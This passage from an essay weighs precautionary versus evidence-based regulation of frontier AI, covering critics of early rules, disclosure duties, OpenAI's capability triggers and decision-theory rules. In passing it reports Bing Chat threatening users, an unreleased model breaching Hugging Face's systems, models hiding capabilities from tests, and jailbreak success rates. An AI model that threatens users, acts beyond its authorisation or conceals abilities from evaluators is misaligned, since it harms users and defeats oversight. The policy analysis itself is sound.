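Other critics think that vivid disasters make people forget to weigh costs against benefits. In *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin proposed an "innovation principle" as an alternative to the precautionary principle. They argue that most innovations benefit society and pose modest, reversible risks, so governments should generally remove obstacles to them and add safeguards where needed. The policy analyst Adam Thierer has long defended the related idea of "permissionless innovation", the freedom to try out new technology without first getting government permission. With Nirit Weiss-Blatt and Taylor Barkley, he describes the alarm about AI as a "technopanic", a wave of public and political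 fear that goes beyond what the evidence supports.

The innovation principle is a sensible default for most software, but it is suited to risks that are modest and reversible. People who worry about engineered pathogens deny that the risks they have in mind are like that. The principle cannot settle this dispute without evidence about the particular danger.

Howell suggests that fear easily turns into legislation because people facing uncertainty want someone to act, even if nobody knows what would help, and politicians want voters to see them acting. A new law can leave the public feeling protected without making anyone safer.

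Several critics saw this pattern in "We Must Act Now", a statement signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers in July 2026. The signatories included 16 Nobel laureates and, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported, the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. The statement is about the economy, though its title sounds like a demand for early rules on dangerous models. In three short paragraphs, the signatories state that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study this and build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing human workers. They do not mention weapons or cyberattacks, or propose any specific law.

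John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, replied on the Cato Institute's podcast *AI*. He said that before calling for a regulation, economists should document a market failure, show that the regulation could fix it, and consider how regulators might fail. In his view, the signatories had done none of this. He said that AI had not yet visibly affected productivity or employment, and that governments could respond to problems if they occurred. He compared AI to early aeroplanes, which were also dangerous, though no regulator told Orville Wright which way to set the flaps.

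Some of the signatories support requiring approval before release. Cochrane's objections to this apply more directly to misuse. A chatbot is a means of communication, so he expects officials who can block one to use that power for censorship. He predicts they would start by asking it who won the 2020 election or what happened at Tiananmen Square. He also suspects that companies that have spent $100 billion on a model want regulation to keep out competitors.

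Cochrane's question about market failure is a fair one to ask about jobs. Amodei's point answers it for misuse, since a company that drops its safeguards saves money while the public bears the added risk. Economists call this an externality, and it is one of the standard reasons for regulation. To meet the rest of Cochrane's test, supporters of a rule would still have to show that it would work and that officials would not abuse it.

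Other critics of the letter did not extend their doubts to misuse. The economics writer Noah Smith refused to sign, arguing on his blog, Noahpinion, that nobody can steer a technology towards helping workers because inventors do not know how people will use their inventions. James Watt, for example, could not have predicted most uses of steam power in 1765. But Smith also called AI "a very severe security threat" and agreed that governments must act on it. His position is consistent, because recognising a weapon is much easier than predicting which jobs a general-purpose technology will create.

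Andrew McAfee, who has written with one of the letter's organisers about technology and work, objected to what he calls "upstream governance", meaning new rules and institutions for problems that may never arise. He rewrote the letter's ending in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, on his blog geekway, to call for the ability "to respond quickly and effectively" to whatever AI brings. Anton Korinek, another organiser, who was then on leave at Anthropic, had already given the main objection to this approach in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt, he said, but AI may give them only a few years, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". For misuse, the disagreement is about whether a quick response could still prevent most of the damage. That is much more likely after a wave of fraud than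 after the release of a contagious virus.

### Defending society instead of restricting models

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, offers the most developed alternative to early restrictions. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. Slow adoption does not protect anyone from misuse, since criminals can use AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it. For misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

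Narayanan and Kapoor, like Anderljung and Hazell, doubt that safeguards on a model can distinguish criminals from honest users. Their example is phishing. An attacker asks a model to write a persuasive email and uses the stolen password to break into a company, but the email on its own could be ordinary marketing. Spam filters, secure browsers and staff training work whether a person or a model wrote the email. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would screen purchases and restrict access to dangerous materials and equipment.

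"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, opposes "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences or bans on open-weight models. It argues that enforcement would have to become ever harsher, because the knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread and training costs keep falling. A society that relied only on these limits would also be poorly prepared if somebody leaked a model.

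They nevertheless support new rules that they expect to help however AI develops: transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, and protection for whistleblowers and safety researchers. They are more cautious about encouraging open-weight models, because they acknowledge that doing so could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

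The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's view of the labour market but thought that AI's unpredictable new abilities justified extraordinary regulation, including bans on selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who are not responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. They do not rule out precaution altogether, and consider voluntary testing before release mild and export controls on chips modest. Their main concern is that governments will go on to license each new model.

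Opponents of such rules cite the history of computing. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to publish bomb-making instructions on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that applied to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking. Free programs have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and defenders have used them to make systems safer.

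Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge weaknesses in their plan. Early internet worms briefly gave attackers a huge advantage, and the two think AI might do the same, putting schools, hospitals and power grids at risk. That makes the low rating for software flaws in 2024 a poor guide to current models. They also admit that the US government has done little to build resilience, which requires new laws, funding and cooperation between agencies. Their plan therefore also depends on a forecast that governments will build defences they have so far neglected.

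Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that restrictions on AI would delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few months at most. They treat this as a reason to put resilience first, but supporters of early rules can cite Bostrom's argument that even a short delay helps if people use it to build defences. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that testing before release could give defenders a head start.

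Safeguards on models may also be more useful against biological attacks than the phishing example suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that training a model to refuse harmful requests makes misuse harder for casual attackers. Amodei most fears an unskilled loner, who is much easier to put off than a foreign intelligence service. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about such weapons is already online. That argument is convincing if a model only repeats what is on a website, but less so if it spends weeks correcting a beginner's mistakes.

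A review in Jotwell points out that the argument against rules based on conjecture leaves room for laws against present harms such as deepfakes. On catastrophic dangers, the Institute for Law & AI takes a different view of how to prepare, arguing that anyone who thinks AI may transform the world has an overwhelmingly strong reason to keep governments' options open, which takes work in advance.

### Who controls the restricted models

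The AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that if the state licenses the development of powerful models, a few companies and governments will have full access to them while everyone else gets a limited version. Those few could then use their advantage to gain more power. Howard would regulate what people do with models and leave development open.

Howell expects the cost of compliance to have a similar effect, because only wealthy firms can afford it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that when many products depend on the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit it in all of them, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

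How much a rule would concentrate the industry depends on what it covers. Training a frontier model is already so expensive that few companies can do it, so testing duties that apply only to the largest developers would add little to the concentration and might favour smaller rivals. A ban on open-weight models would add more, because small firms and universities depend on models they can download and adapt. Supporters of early rules can reply that open-weight models are also the only kind that no one can withdraw after release. Better drafting can reduce the conflict between dispersing power and keeping dangerous tools out of reach, but it cannot remove it.

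### No new rules, or narrower ones

At one end of the range of critics, Basharzad (2026) concludes in *We Need to Do Nothing About AI* that governments should do nothing until there is clear evidence of widespread economic harm. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, holds a similar view. In Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini's *Steven Sinofsky* (2026), he argues that governments are rushing to regulate a technology they do not yet understand, and that existing laws may already cover many of its risks. Most of the other critics would accept some new rules, provided they are narrow.

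The difference matters to a regulator whose testers warn that a new model may help a novice make a weapon, but cannot prove it. None of these writers discusses exactly that case, but their positions suggest different advice:

| Critic | Likely advice to the regulator |
|---|---|
| Sinofsky, Cochrane | Allow the release and enforce existing law against anyone who misuses the model |
| Casado | Allow the release unless research shows that the model adds a new class of risk |
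| Howell | Write rules for specific dangerous uses, and provide redress for victims |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Screen orders for dangerous materials and warn defenders, perhaps after voluntary tests, but require no licence |

The critics also differ in what would change their minds. Cochrane would respond to problems once they occur, which for a biological weapon means after an attack. Casado asks for thorough research on marginal risk, which researchers can do before anyone is hurt. If an experiment showed that a model gave novices a large, new ability to make a weapon, Casado's standard would allow a new rule, but Cochrane's might still require waiting.

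## The case for rules that gather evidence first

Casado and other critics want evidence of marginal risk before governments write new rules for AI. Much of that evidence would have to come from AI developers, who may prefer not to look for it. Advocates of evidence-seeking rules therefore want the first rules to produce that evidence.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, make this case in the most detail. They agree that policy needs evidence, but they object to demanding a high standard of proof for every kind of rule, including rules that would only make companies disclose what they know. If legislators reject a reporting duty because nobody has proved the danger, they may never get the information needed to prove it.

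### Why the existing evidence is skewed

Companies choose what to disclose. Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web that Microsoft announced in February 2023, sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the faults but never published a report on the decisions that led to them. Lawyers also advise companies to be careful about putting dangers in writing, because an engineer's email about a possible defect can be used against the company in court. A company that investigates its product thoroughly may therefore be worse off than one that does not.

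Researchers also learn most about what is easy to measure. They can readily test whether a model makes openly hateful statements and train it to stop, but the model may still associate some groups of people with unflattering ideas in ways that are harder to detect. Research on misuse has the same problem, since a tester can count how many virology questions a model answers correctly but not how many people would act on the answers.

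A lack of past disasters can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Nine successes are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because even if each flight had a 1 in 20 chance of disaster, all nine would be safe about 63 per cent of the time (0.95⁹).

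The last source of bias is the researchers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. Abdalla and Abdalla found in 2020 that a large majority of the computer science academics they studied had at some point worked for big technology companies or taken their money. Birhane and colleagues examined 100 influential machine-learning papers and found that they stressed performance far more than users' rights or ethical principles.

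Some of these biases can exaggerate danger, since a company that sells powerful models may gain from overstating what they can do. Selective disclosure is probably the most important bias for catastrophic misuse, because the developer may be the only one able to study a model before release.

### The comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels

Casper and colleagues add that industries have often tried to delay regulation by calling for more research. They quote three warnings against acting on weak evidence, which are hard to tell apart, and invite readers to guess the source of each. The first is from a cancer doctor's testimony to the US Congress on tobacco in 1965, the second is from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer against action on climate change, and the third is from a letter about SB 1047 that Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress sent to Newsom in 2024.

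This history shows that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but people with honest doubts make the same demand. Fossil fuel companies misled the public while their internal reports predicted severe harm. Casper and colleagues give no example of an AI company hiding comparable findings about weapons, and some AI executives, including Amodei, warn of the danger themselves. The history supports disclosure rules much better than it supports bans, since disclosure would have exposed the internal reports.

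### Rules about what developers do and how they do it

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. For AI, banning the release of any model that can help design a pathogen would be substantive. Requiring developers to test large models for that ability and report the results would be process regulation.

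Weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not necessarily a decisive one, because the rule may block something useful without preventing any harm. But weak evidence is a reason to adopt a process rule, since the rule would produce the missing evidence.

The paper sets out 15 policy goals, all of them process-based. Under some of them:

- Developers would register frontier models with the government, including models they do not release.
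- They would assess each model's risks and report the results, and an independent body would make its own assessment.
- They would monitor how people use a model after release and report on its effects.
- They would document their security measures, their computing resources and any procedure for shutting a model down.
- They would report serious incidents promptly, and the law would protect employees who reveal violations.

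Casper and colleagues count nine of the 15 goals as fully adopted by the European Union by February 2025, and only one by the United States, a government institute for AI safety. No country had adopted the proposal to let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. Casper and colleagues want this because expecting such a comparison gives a company a reason to take good precautions. A duty to keep these documents that applies to every company also removes the advantage of not writing things down.

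Process rules can use cruder criteria than bans. Wang and Barocas objected that a model's size and the computing power used to train it are poor indicators of harm. Casper and colleagues accept that they can be, but point out that a misplaced registration threshold only makes some companies do unnecessary paperwork. This argument is convincing for registration but less so for independent assessments, which take time and may delay a release. However, several leading developers had already promised to assess risks.

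Experience in other dangerous industries offers some support for rules that gather evidence first. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, describe how makers of aircraft software must document their work throughout the software's life so that authorities can audit it, and argue that this has helped innovation by making liability clearer. As a warning, they cite Japanese nuclear operators, who followed formal procedures before the Fukushima disaster of 2011 while overlooking uncomfortable facts. Requiring documents does little good unless someone competent reads them and asks questions.

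### A rival paper with similar proposals

Casper and colleagues were partly answering *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). The 17 researchers wrote that the evidence of risk should meet a high standard if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", because major legislation without a clear understanding of the risks may do more harm than good. They did not define "highly committal". Their paper appeared during the dispute over SB 1047, and Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noted that many of those then calling for evidence-based policy were critics of the bill.

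Both papers say that scientists understand AI's risks poorly, and both favour more transparency, testing before release and reports of harm afterwards. Bommasani and colleagues even suggested a registry of capable models, but they left many details to further research, including what developers should report and to whom. They also said there was no solid evidence for the computing thresholds in the EU's AI Act and in a US executive order. Casper and colleagues would impose the duties now and improve the thresholds later. They found the other paper's milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, so vague that existing work arguably met some of them already, and they worried that others could use similar arguments to delay action.

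In July 2025 the same 17 researchers and three others published a new version that came much closer to the position of Casper and colleagues. They recommended that governments protect outsiders who test models in good faith and require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, especially to the public. They acknowledged that the tobacco industry had exploited uncertainty to delay regulation. They still wanted governments to give companies incentives to test models before release, whereas Casper and colleagues would allow governments to require testing.

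Casper and colleagues also criticised the 2024 paper for not disclosing conflicts of interest. Five of its authors had ties to companies that regulation might affect. They included Meta's vice-president of AI research and co-founders of World Labs, Together.ai and Databricks, but the paper listed only their academic posts. In October 2024 the group added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations and were giving their personal views, but it did not name the companies. The 2025 version names many of them, including World Labs for Fei-Fei Li and Databricks for Ion Stoica. That resolves most of the disclosure complaint, though ten months late. The ties are a reason to read the argument carefully, but they do not show that it is wrong.

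### How a trigger works

Evidence is of little use if nobody has decided what to do with it. Bommasani and colleagues therefore proposed a "blueprint" that matches possible developments, such as a specific capability, to policy responses. Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes a similar idea, in which a developer or government commits in advance to having certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delaying deployment if necessary.

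Triggers appeal to people who disagree about the future. Someone who expects AI to make cyberattacks easy within a year can accept the same trigger as someone who thinks it never will, because the sceptic expects that the safeguard will never be needed.

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability if it could plausibly cause severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares a model's help to novices with the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline keeps a series of small increases in that help from going unnoticed.

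OpenAI also requires that testers be able to measure the capability. This makes sense for a trigger, but it again favours dangers that are easy to measure. OpenAI keeps a separate research list for some dangers that it cannot yet measure rigorously.

### From test to safeguard

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model set off one of these triggers in August 2026. Under the 2025 framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

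On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on early tests, it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. The company in effect applied the precautionary principle to itself by pausing work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and starting to monitor the model's reasoning for signs of dangerous actions.

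OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that followed. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this version than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

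According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. By then it had trained the model to refuse more requests for help with attacks, added monitoring of risky accounts, and decided to limit the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first.

The precautions took substantial computing power and time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The company also paused some training for two weeks, only partly because of Astra. Another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

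The trigger changed what OpenAI did. But OpenAI chose the threshold, ran most of the tests it reported, worked out the safeguards after it had the model, and then judged them sufficient. It also continued some Astra work throughout rather than halting it all.

The safeguards are imperfect too. In tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to get round its restrictions, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). In practice, other safeguards might stop the attacker, and OpenAI can close an account after suspicious attempts.

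### Whether reporting leads to licensing

Many opponents of regulation would tolerate a reporting duty if they were sure it would lead to nothing more. Kapoor and Narayanan fear licensing above all, and reporting could lead to it. An agency that collects reports might hire people to read them, find some of the results alarming and ask for the power to act on them.

Casper and colleagues accept that regulation sometimes creeps in this way and that it can hurt companies. They reply that the reports would lead to stricter rules only by persuading legislators, and that a democracy should not be protected from information. Their reply assumes that officials read the evidence fairly. An agency whose job is to look for danger may overrate what it finds, especially if developers have to report risks but not benefits. On the other hand, years of reassuring reports would give opponents of licensing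 their best argument.

Some supporters of early oversight expect the rules to change. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose starting with broad principles, such as that frontier AI should be safe and secure, and having regulators closely supervise how developers apply them. They expect more specific rules to follow as regulators gain expertise. More specific rules are not always stricter, and developers may welcome the certainty. But the worry that early rules will become stricter is reasonable, and Amodei himself has moved from calling for transparency to calling for binding tests.

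### Whether measurement protects anyone

Advocates of precaution worry instead that governments will wait too long to act. The Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) supports reporting duties even if current safety tests are poor, but argues that governments need not wait for a first disaster before doing more. It points out that geologists were reasonably confident Mount St Helens would erupt, although the volcano had been quiet for over a century. The analogy to AI is weaker than it seems, because geologists had studied many other eruptions.

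A more serious problem is that reporting duties don't let a regulator block a release. A regulator with only the powers in Casper and colleagues' 15 goals could read a company's warning that its new model may help a novice make a biological weapon, publish part of it and protect the employee who wrote it, but could not stop the company from releasing the model. A court might later use the company's documents as evidence against it, but that would not undo an epidemic. For irreversible harms, reporting duties need a trigger for action that someone other than the developer can enforce.

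Companies can also loosen voluntary triggers. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", would now consider releasing one with "critical risk" if a rival had already released something similar. This reasoning resembles the marginal-risk test, since a second dangerous model may add little risk beyond the first. But if every company reasons this way, they all end up with the safety standard of the least careful one.

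Even an unchanged trigger may be open to interpretation. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported on GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing it without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the company's framework required and California's SB 53 had made binding. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. It called its own wording ambiguous and admitted that it had no definitive test for such independence. The framework mentions independence in its description of the risk but not in its list of required safeguards, which favours the watchdog's reading.

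*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that AI systems have already done, or nearly done, things that a cautious person in 2020 might have named as grounds for a pause, such as behaving deceptively. Developers carried on because nobody had written those triggers down, and a trigger is useful only if someone sets it before the capability looks normal.

Tests can also miss dangerous capabilities. Suppose 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test catches eight of them and never raises a false alarm. Of the 92 models that pass, two are dangerous, or about 2 per cent. If models learn to recognise tests and hide what they can do, the test may catch only four of the ten. Six of the 96 models that pass are then dangerous, or about 6 per cent. OpenAI's framework allows for this by instructing testers to overcome such concealment or to assume a conservative upper limit for the model's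 real ability.

A threshold may also be too high. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, so the model that broke into Hugging Face had not triggered that rating. The break-in was an unauthorised action by a model rather than misuse by a person, but it shows that a model can do real damage below its developer's Critical threshold. Developers can reduce this risk by setting triggers well below the point at which they expect serious harm, and by acting when they cannot rule a capability out. Both precautions will delay more models that later turn out to be safe.

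## How much evidence should be needed before acting

OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra because early tests could not rule out a dangerous ability, which is a low standard of evidence. Whether that standard was sensible depends on how much people stood to lose from too much or too little caution. Decision theorists have several rules for comparing such losses, and these rules can lead to opposite decisions on the same facts.

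### Three decision rules on one table

Suppose a government can either adopt an early rule on a new kind of AI model or wait. The rule costs $10 billion whatever happens. If misuse proves catastrophic, the rule prevents most of the damage, but a further $100 billion is still lost. Waiting costs nothing if misuse stays minor and $1,000 billion if it proves catastrophic. The probability of catastrophic misuse is *p*.

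| Choice | Loss if misuse stays minor | Loss if misuse proves catastrophic | Expected loss | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early rule | 10 | 110 | 10 + 100*p* | 110 | 10 |
| Wait | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000*p* | 1,000 | 890 |

Expected loss is calculated by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results. The early rule is better when 10 + 100*p* is less than 1,000*p*, which is when *p* is above 10/900, or about 1.1 per cent. At 5 per cent, the expected loss is 15 with the early rule and 50 with waiting. At 1 in 10,000, the government would spend 10 to prevent an expected loss of 0.09.

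Maximin compares only the worst losses, which are 110 with the rule and 1,000 without it. It therefore favours the rule at any probability, whether 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 billion.

Regret is the difference between the loss someone suffers and the smallest loss they could have had in the same circumstances. If misuse stays minor, a government that adopted the rule has a regret of 10, the amount it spent. If misuse proves catastrophic, a government that waited has a regret of 890, the loss it could have avoided. Under minimax regret, the government chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which here is again the rule.

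The three criteria disagree if the rule is expensive. At a cost of 500 instead of 10, maximin still favours the rule, because the worst-case loss is 600 with it and 1,000 with waiting. Minimax regret favours waiting, because the largest regret is 400 for waiting and 500 for the rule. Expected value favours the rule only if the probability of catastrophe is above about 56 per cent.

A government can use maximin or minimax regret without knowing *p*, the probability of catastrophe, which is useful when nobody can estimate it. But evidence that *p* is low would not change the decision unless it ruled out the catastrophe altogether. This is a drawback for anyone who wants policy to follow the evidence.

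### When the precaution has a worst case of its own

The table includes no harm from the rule beyond its cost of 10. Suppose the rule also keeps the model from researchers who would have used it to develop a vaccine, and an epidemic then causes a loss of 1,200 that the vaccine would have prevented. If the epidemic and the attack never happen together, the worst loss is now 1,210 with the rule and 1,000 without it, so maximin favours waiting. A supporter of the rule can reverse this result by describing an attack that would cause a loss of 1,300. The choice under maximin thus depends on the worst outcome anyone describes for each option, however unlikely that outcome is.

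Minimax regret is a little harder to manipulate in this way, because it counts only the part of a loss that the choice could have changed. It also favours waiting if the vaccine would have prevented the whole 1,200. But if the vaccine would have prevented only 800, the rule is still better, because its largest regret is 810, compared with 890 for waiting.

Expected value changes more gradually. With a 5 per cent chance of catastrophic misuse, the rule is still worthwhile if the chance that it leads to the 1,200 loss is below about 2.9 per cent. But the government now has to estimate two probabilities, and it has no record to base either estimate on.

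The same difficulty is behind the best-known objection to the precautionary principle. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argued that strong versions lead "in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment, so a rule against creating such risks forbids every option. For example, blocking an AI model may slow medical research, allowing it may help a poisoner, and restricting it to a few vetted users may leave hospitals without a tool they need to find flaws in their software.

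Sunstein argues that many people find the principle helpful because they look at only some of the risks. They mind losses more than they value equal gains, so a danger from a new technology weighs more than a cure it might have produced. They tend to think that nature is benign and that danger comes from human meddling. They pay more attention to risks that come easily to mind than to common ones, and a vivid outcome can make them ignore how probable it is. They also overlook the side effects of regulation.

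These habits can distort judgement in the other direction too. Someone who has never lived through an engineered epidemic may find it hard to take one seriously. Sunstein is also criticising the strong version of the principle. He accepts that even a low risk can justify regulation, much as a small chance of fire justifies buying a smoke alarm. His objection largely doesn't apply to the Rio version, since it only prevents governments from using a lack of proof as an excuse for delay.

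### Conditions for guarding against the worst

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to defend the principle by limiting when it applies. Sunstein discusses Gardiner's proposal in a later essay, *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, which is about cases where the odds are unknown. The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote "We simply do not know" about such cases.

Gardiner took three conditions for using maximin from the political philosopher John Rawls:

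- The person choosing has no reliable probabilities.
- She cares little about the gains she would give up by playing safe.
- The riskier option could lead to an outcome that she can hardly accept.

He added that the threat must be realistic. In his example, one option either pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other either pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, it would be foolish to risk being shot for an extra $50.

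In Gardiner's version of the principle, the condition about gains matters most for frontier AI. Society would give up little by requiring filters like Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers, so maximin can support them. A ban on new frontier models would fail the condition, because society would also give up whatever those models might do for medicine, science and income.

Sunstein thinks the condition about gains comes close to making the argument trivial, because people should obviously remove a possible catastrophe if they can do so by giving up almost nothing. Real disputes are about precautions that require giving up a lot. He would instead ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people would give up to avoid it. Suppose a technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million, and nobody knows the odds. Maximin would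 require a ban, which seems absurd just to avoid a $10 million loss. If the possible loss were an epidemic, a ban would be much easier to defend.

He also imagines a society facing 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with many lesser disasters that are quite likely. If it spends all it can on preventing the first catastrophe, it may have nothing left for a disaster with a 90 per cent chance of happening. AI is one of several such dangers competing for money and attention, and maximin provides no way to divide a budget among them.

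Economists have objected that maximin makes sense only for someone infinitely averse to risk. Sunstein answers that this objection assumes people know the probabilities, and under real uncertainty they don't. He admits that such complete ignorance is rare. Often a regulator can give a range, and then she may not need maximin. If she believes that the probability of catastrophic misuse is between 2 and 30 per cent, the early rule is the better choice in the first table throughout that range. If her range is 0.1 to 5 per cent, it includes the 1.1 per cent threshold, and she has to find out more or use her judgement.

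*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that people may reasonably give extra weight to worse outcomes, without ignoring the others, even when they know the odds. As a crude illustration, if the government counts every loss in the catastrophic column three times, the threshold for the early rule falls from 1.1 to about 0.4 per cent. Unlike maximin, this approach still lets evidence about probability change the decision.

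Some losses may deserve special treatment because nobody recovers from them. Nassim Taleb and colleagues argued in 2014 for strict precaution where a harm could spread through a whole system and end in ruin. Small risks of ruin add up. A society that accepts a 1 per cent chance of ruin every year has a 63 per cent chance of ruin within a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The argument applies better to a contagious pathogen than to fraud, which harms one victim at a time. Taleb and colleagues applied it to genetically modified crops, an example that Sunstein thinks now looks badly out of date. If he is right, the example shows how easily people mistake an unfamiliar technology for a ruinous one.

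Despite his objections in 2003, Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a real catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He writes, "And if we end up taking too many precautions, well, so be it." He still rejects maximin as a general rule and says regulators should consider the best case as well as the worst. Others doubt that any single principle can guide precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a collection of practices from navigation matches people's intuitions about caution better than Gardiner's principle does.

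### Making a precaution pass its own test

The philosopher Daniel Steel offers another response to Sunstein's objection. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), he treats precaution as a family of rules that combine harm, evidence and remedy in different ways, and requires each rule to be proportional. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, proportionality has two parts. Consistency means that a version of the principle must not recommend against the very precaution it recommends. Efficiency means that it should favor less costly precautions.

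A regulator might defend the rule that delayed the vaccine by arguing that the unrestricted model could plausibly cause mass death. But her restriction could also plausibly cause mass death, so by the same reasoning she should drop it, and it fails the consistency test. She can then change the remedy, for instance by letting vetted vaccine researchers use the full model. Or she can require stronger evidence of harm, in which case misuse may meet the new standard while the delayed vaccine does not, or the reverse. If several remedies pass, efficiency requires her to choose the least burdensome, so she would choose a filter on a few dangerous subjects before a ban.

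Steel's consistency test prevents the principle from forbidding everything, but a regulator still has to decide how plausible a danger must be. If any imaginable mechanism counts, almost every precaution will fail the test, because someone can always imagine how it might backfire. Requiring a proven mechanism would make the principle useless. Druzin and colleagues stress the general agreement that the risk of extinction from AI is "non-zero". They use this as a reason not to dismiss the danger, but it doesn't establish how plausible a danger must be, since almost no risk is exactly zero.

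Martin Peterson, another philosopher, made a more formal argument against the principle in 2006. He examined versions under which people should prefer whichever act is less likely to have a fatal outcome. If one policy carries a 1 per cent chance of mass death and another carries a 0.999 per cent chance, these versions always favour the second, even if choosing it means giving up a cure for cancer. Yet most people think a great benefit can outweigh a small enough increase in danger. Peterson proved that the principle conflicts with this view when combined with other ordinary requirements of rational choice, and concluded that it is incoherent as a decision rule.

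Thomas Boyer-Kassem replied in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) that Peterson had not captured what the principle means and had assumed too readily that people can trade any danger against any benefit. He added that the principle generally applies only when nobody can assign precise probabilities, and that it can be used to choose between actions, to set conditions on how officials make decisions, or to guide how they form beliefs.

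Peterson's proof is a good reason to avoid any rule that gives safety absolute priority, however small the gain in safety. It does little to weaken the case for a duty to test a model before release, because that duty governs how developers and officials reach a decision but not what they decide. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* likewise criticizes versions of the principle that can override cost-benefit analysis. Rio's version is not one of them, because it calls for cost-effective measures.

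### The antibiotics case

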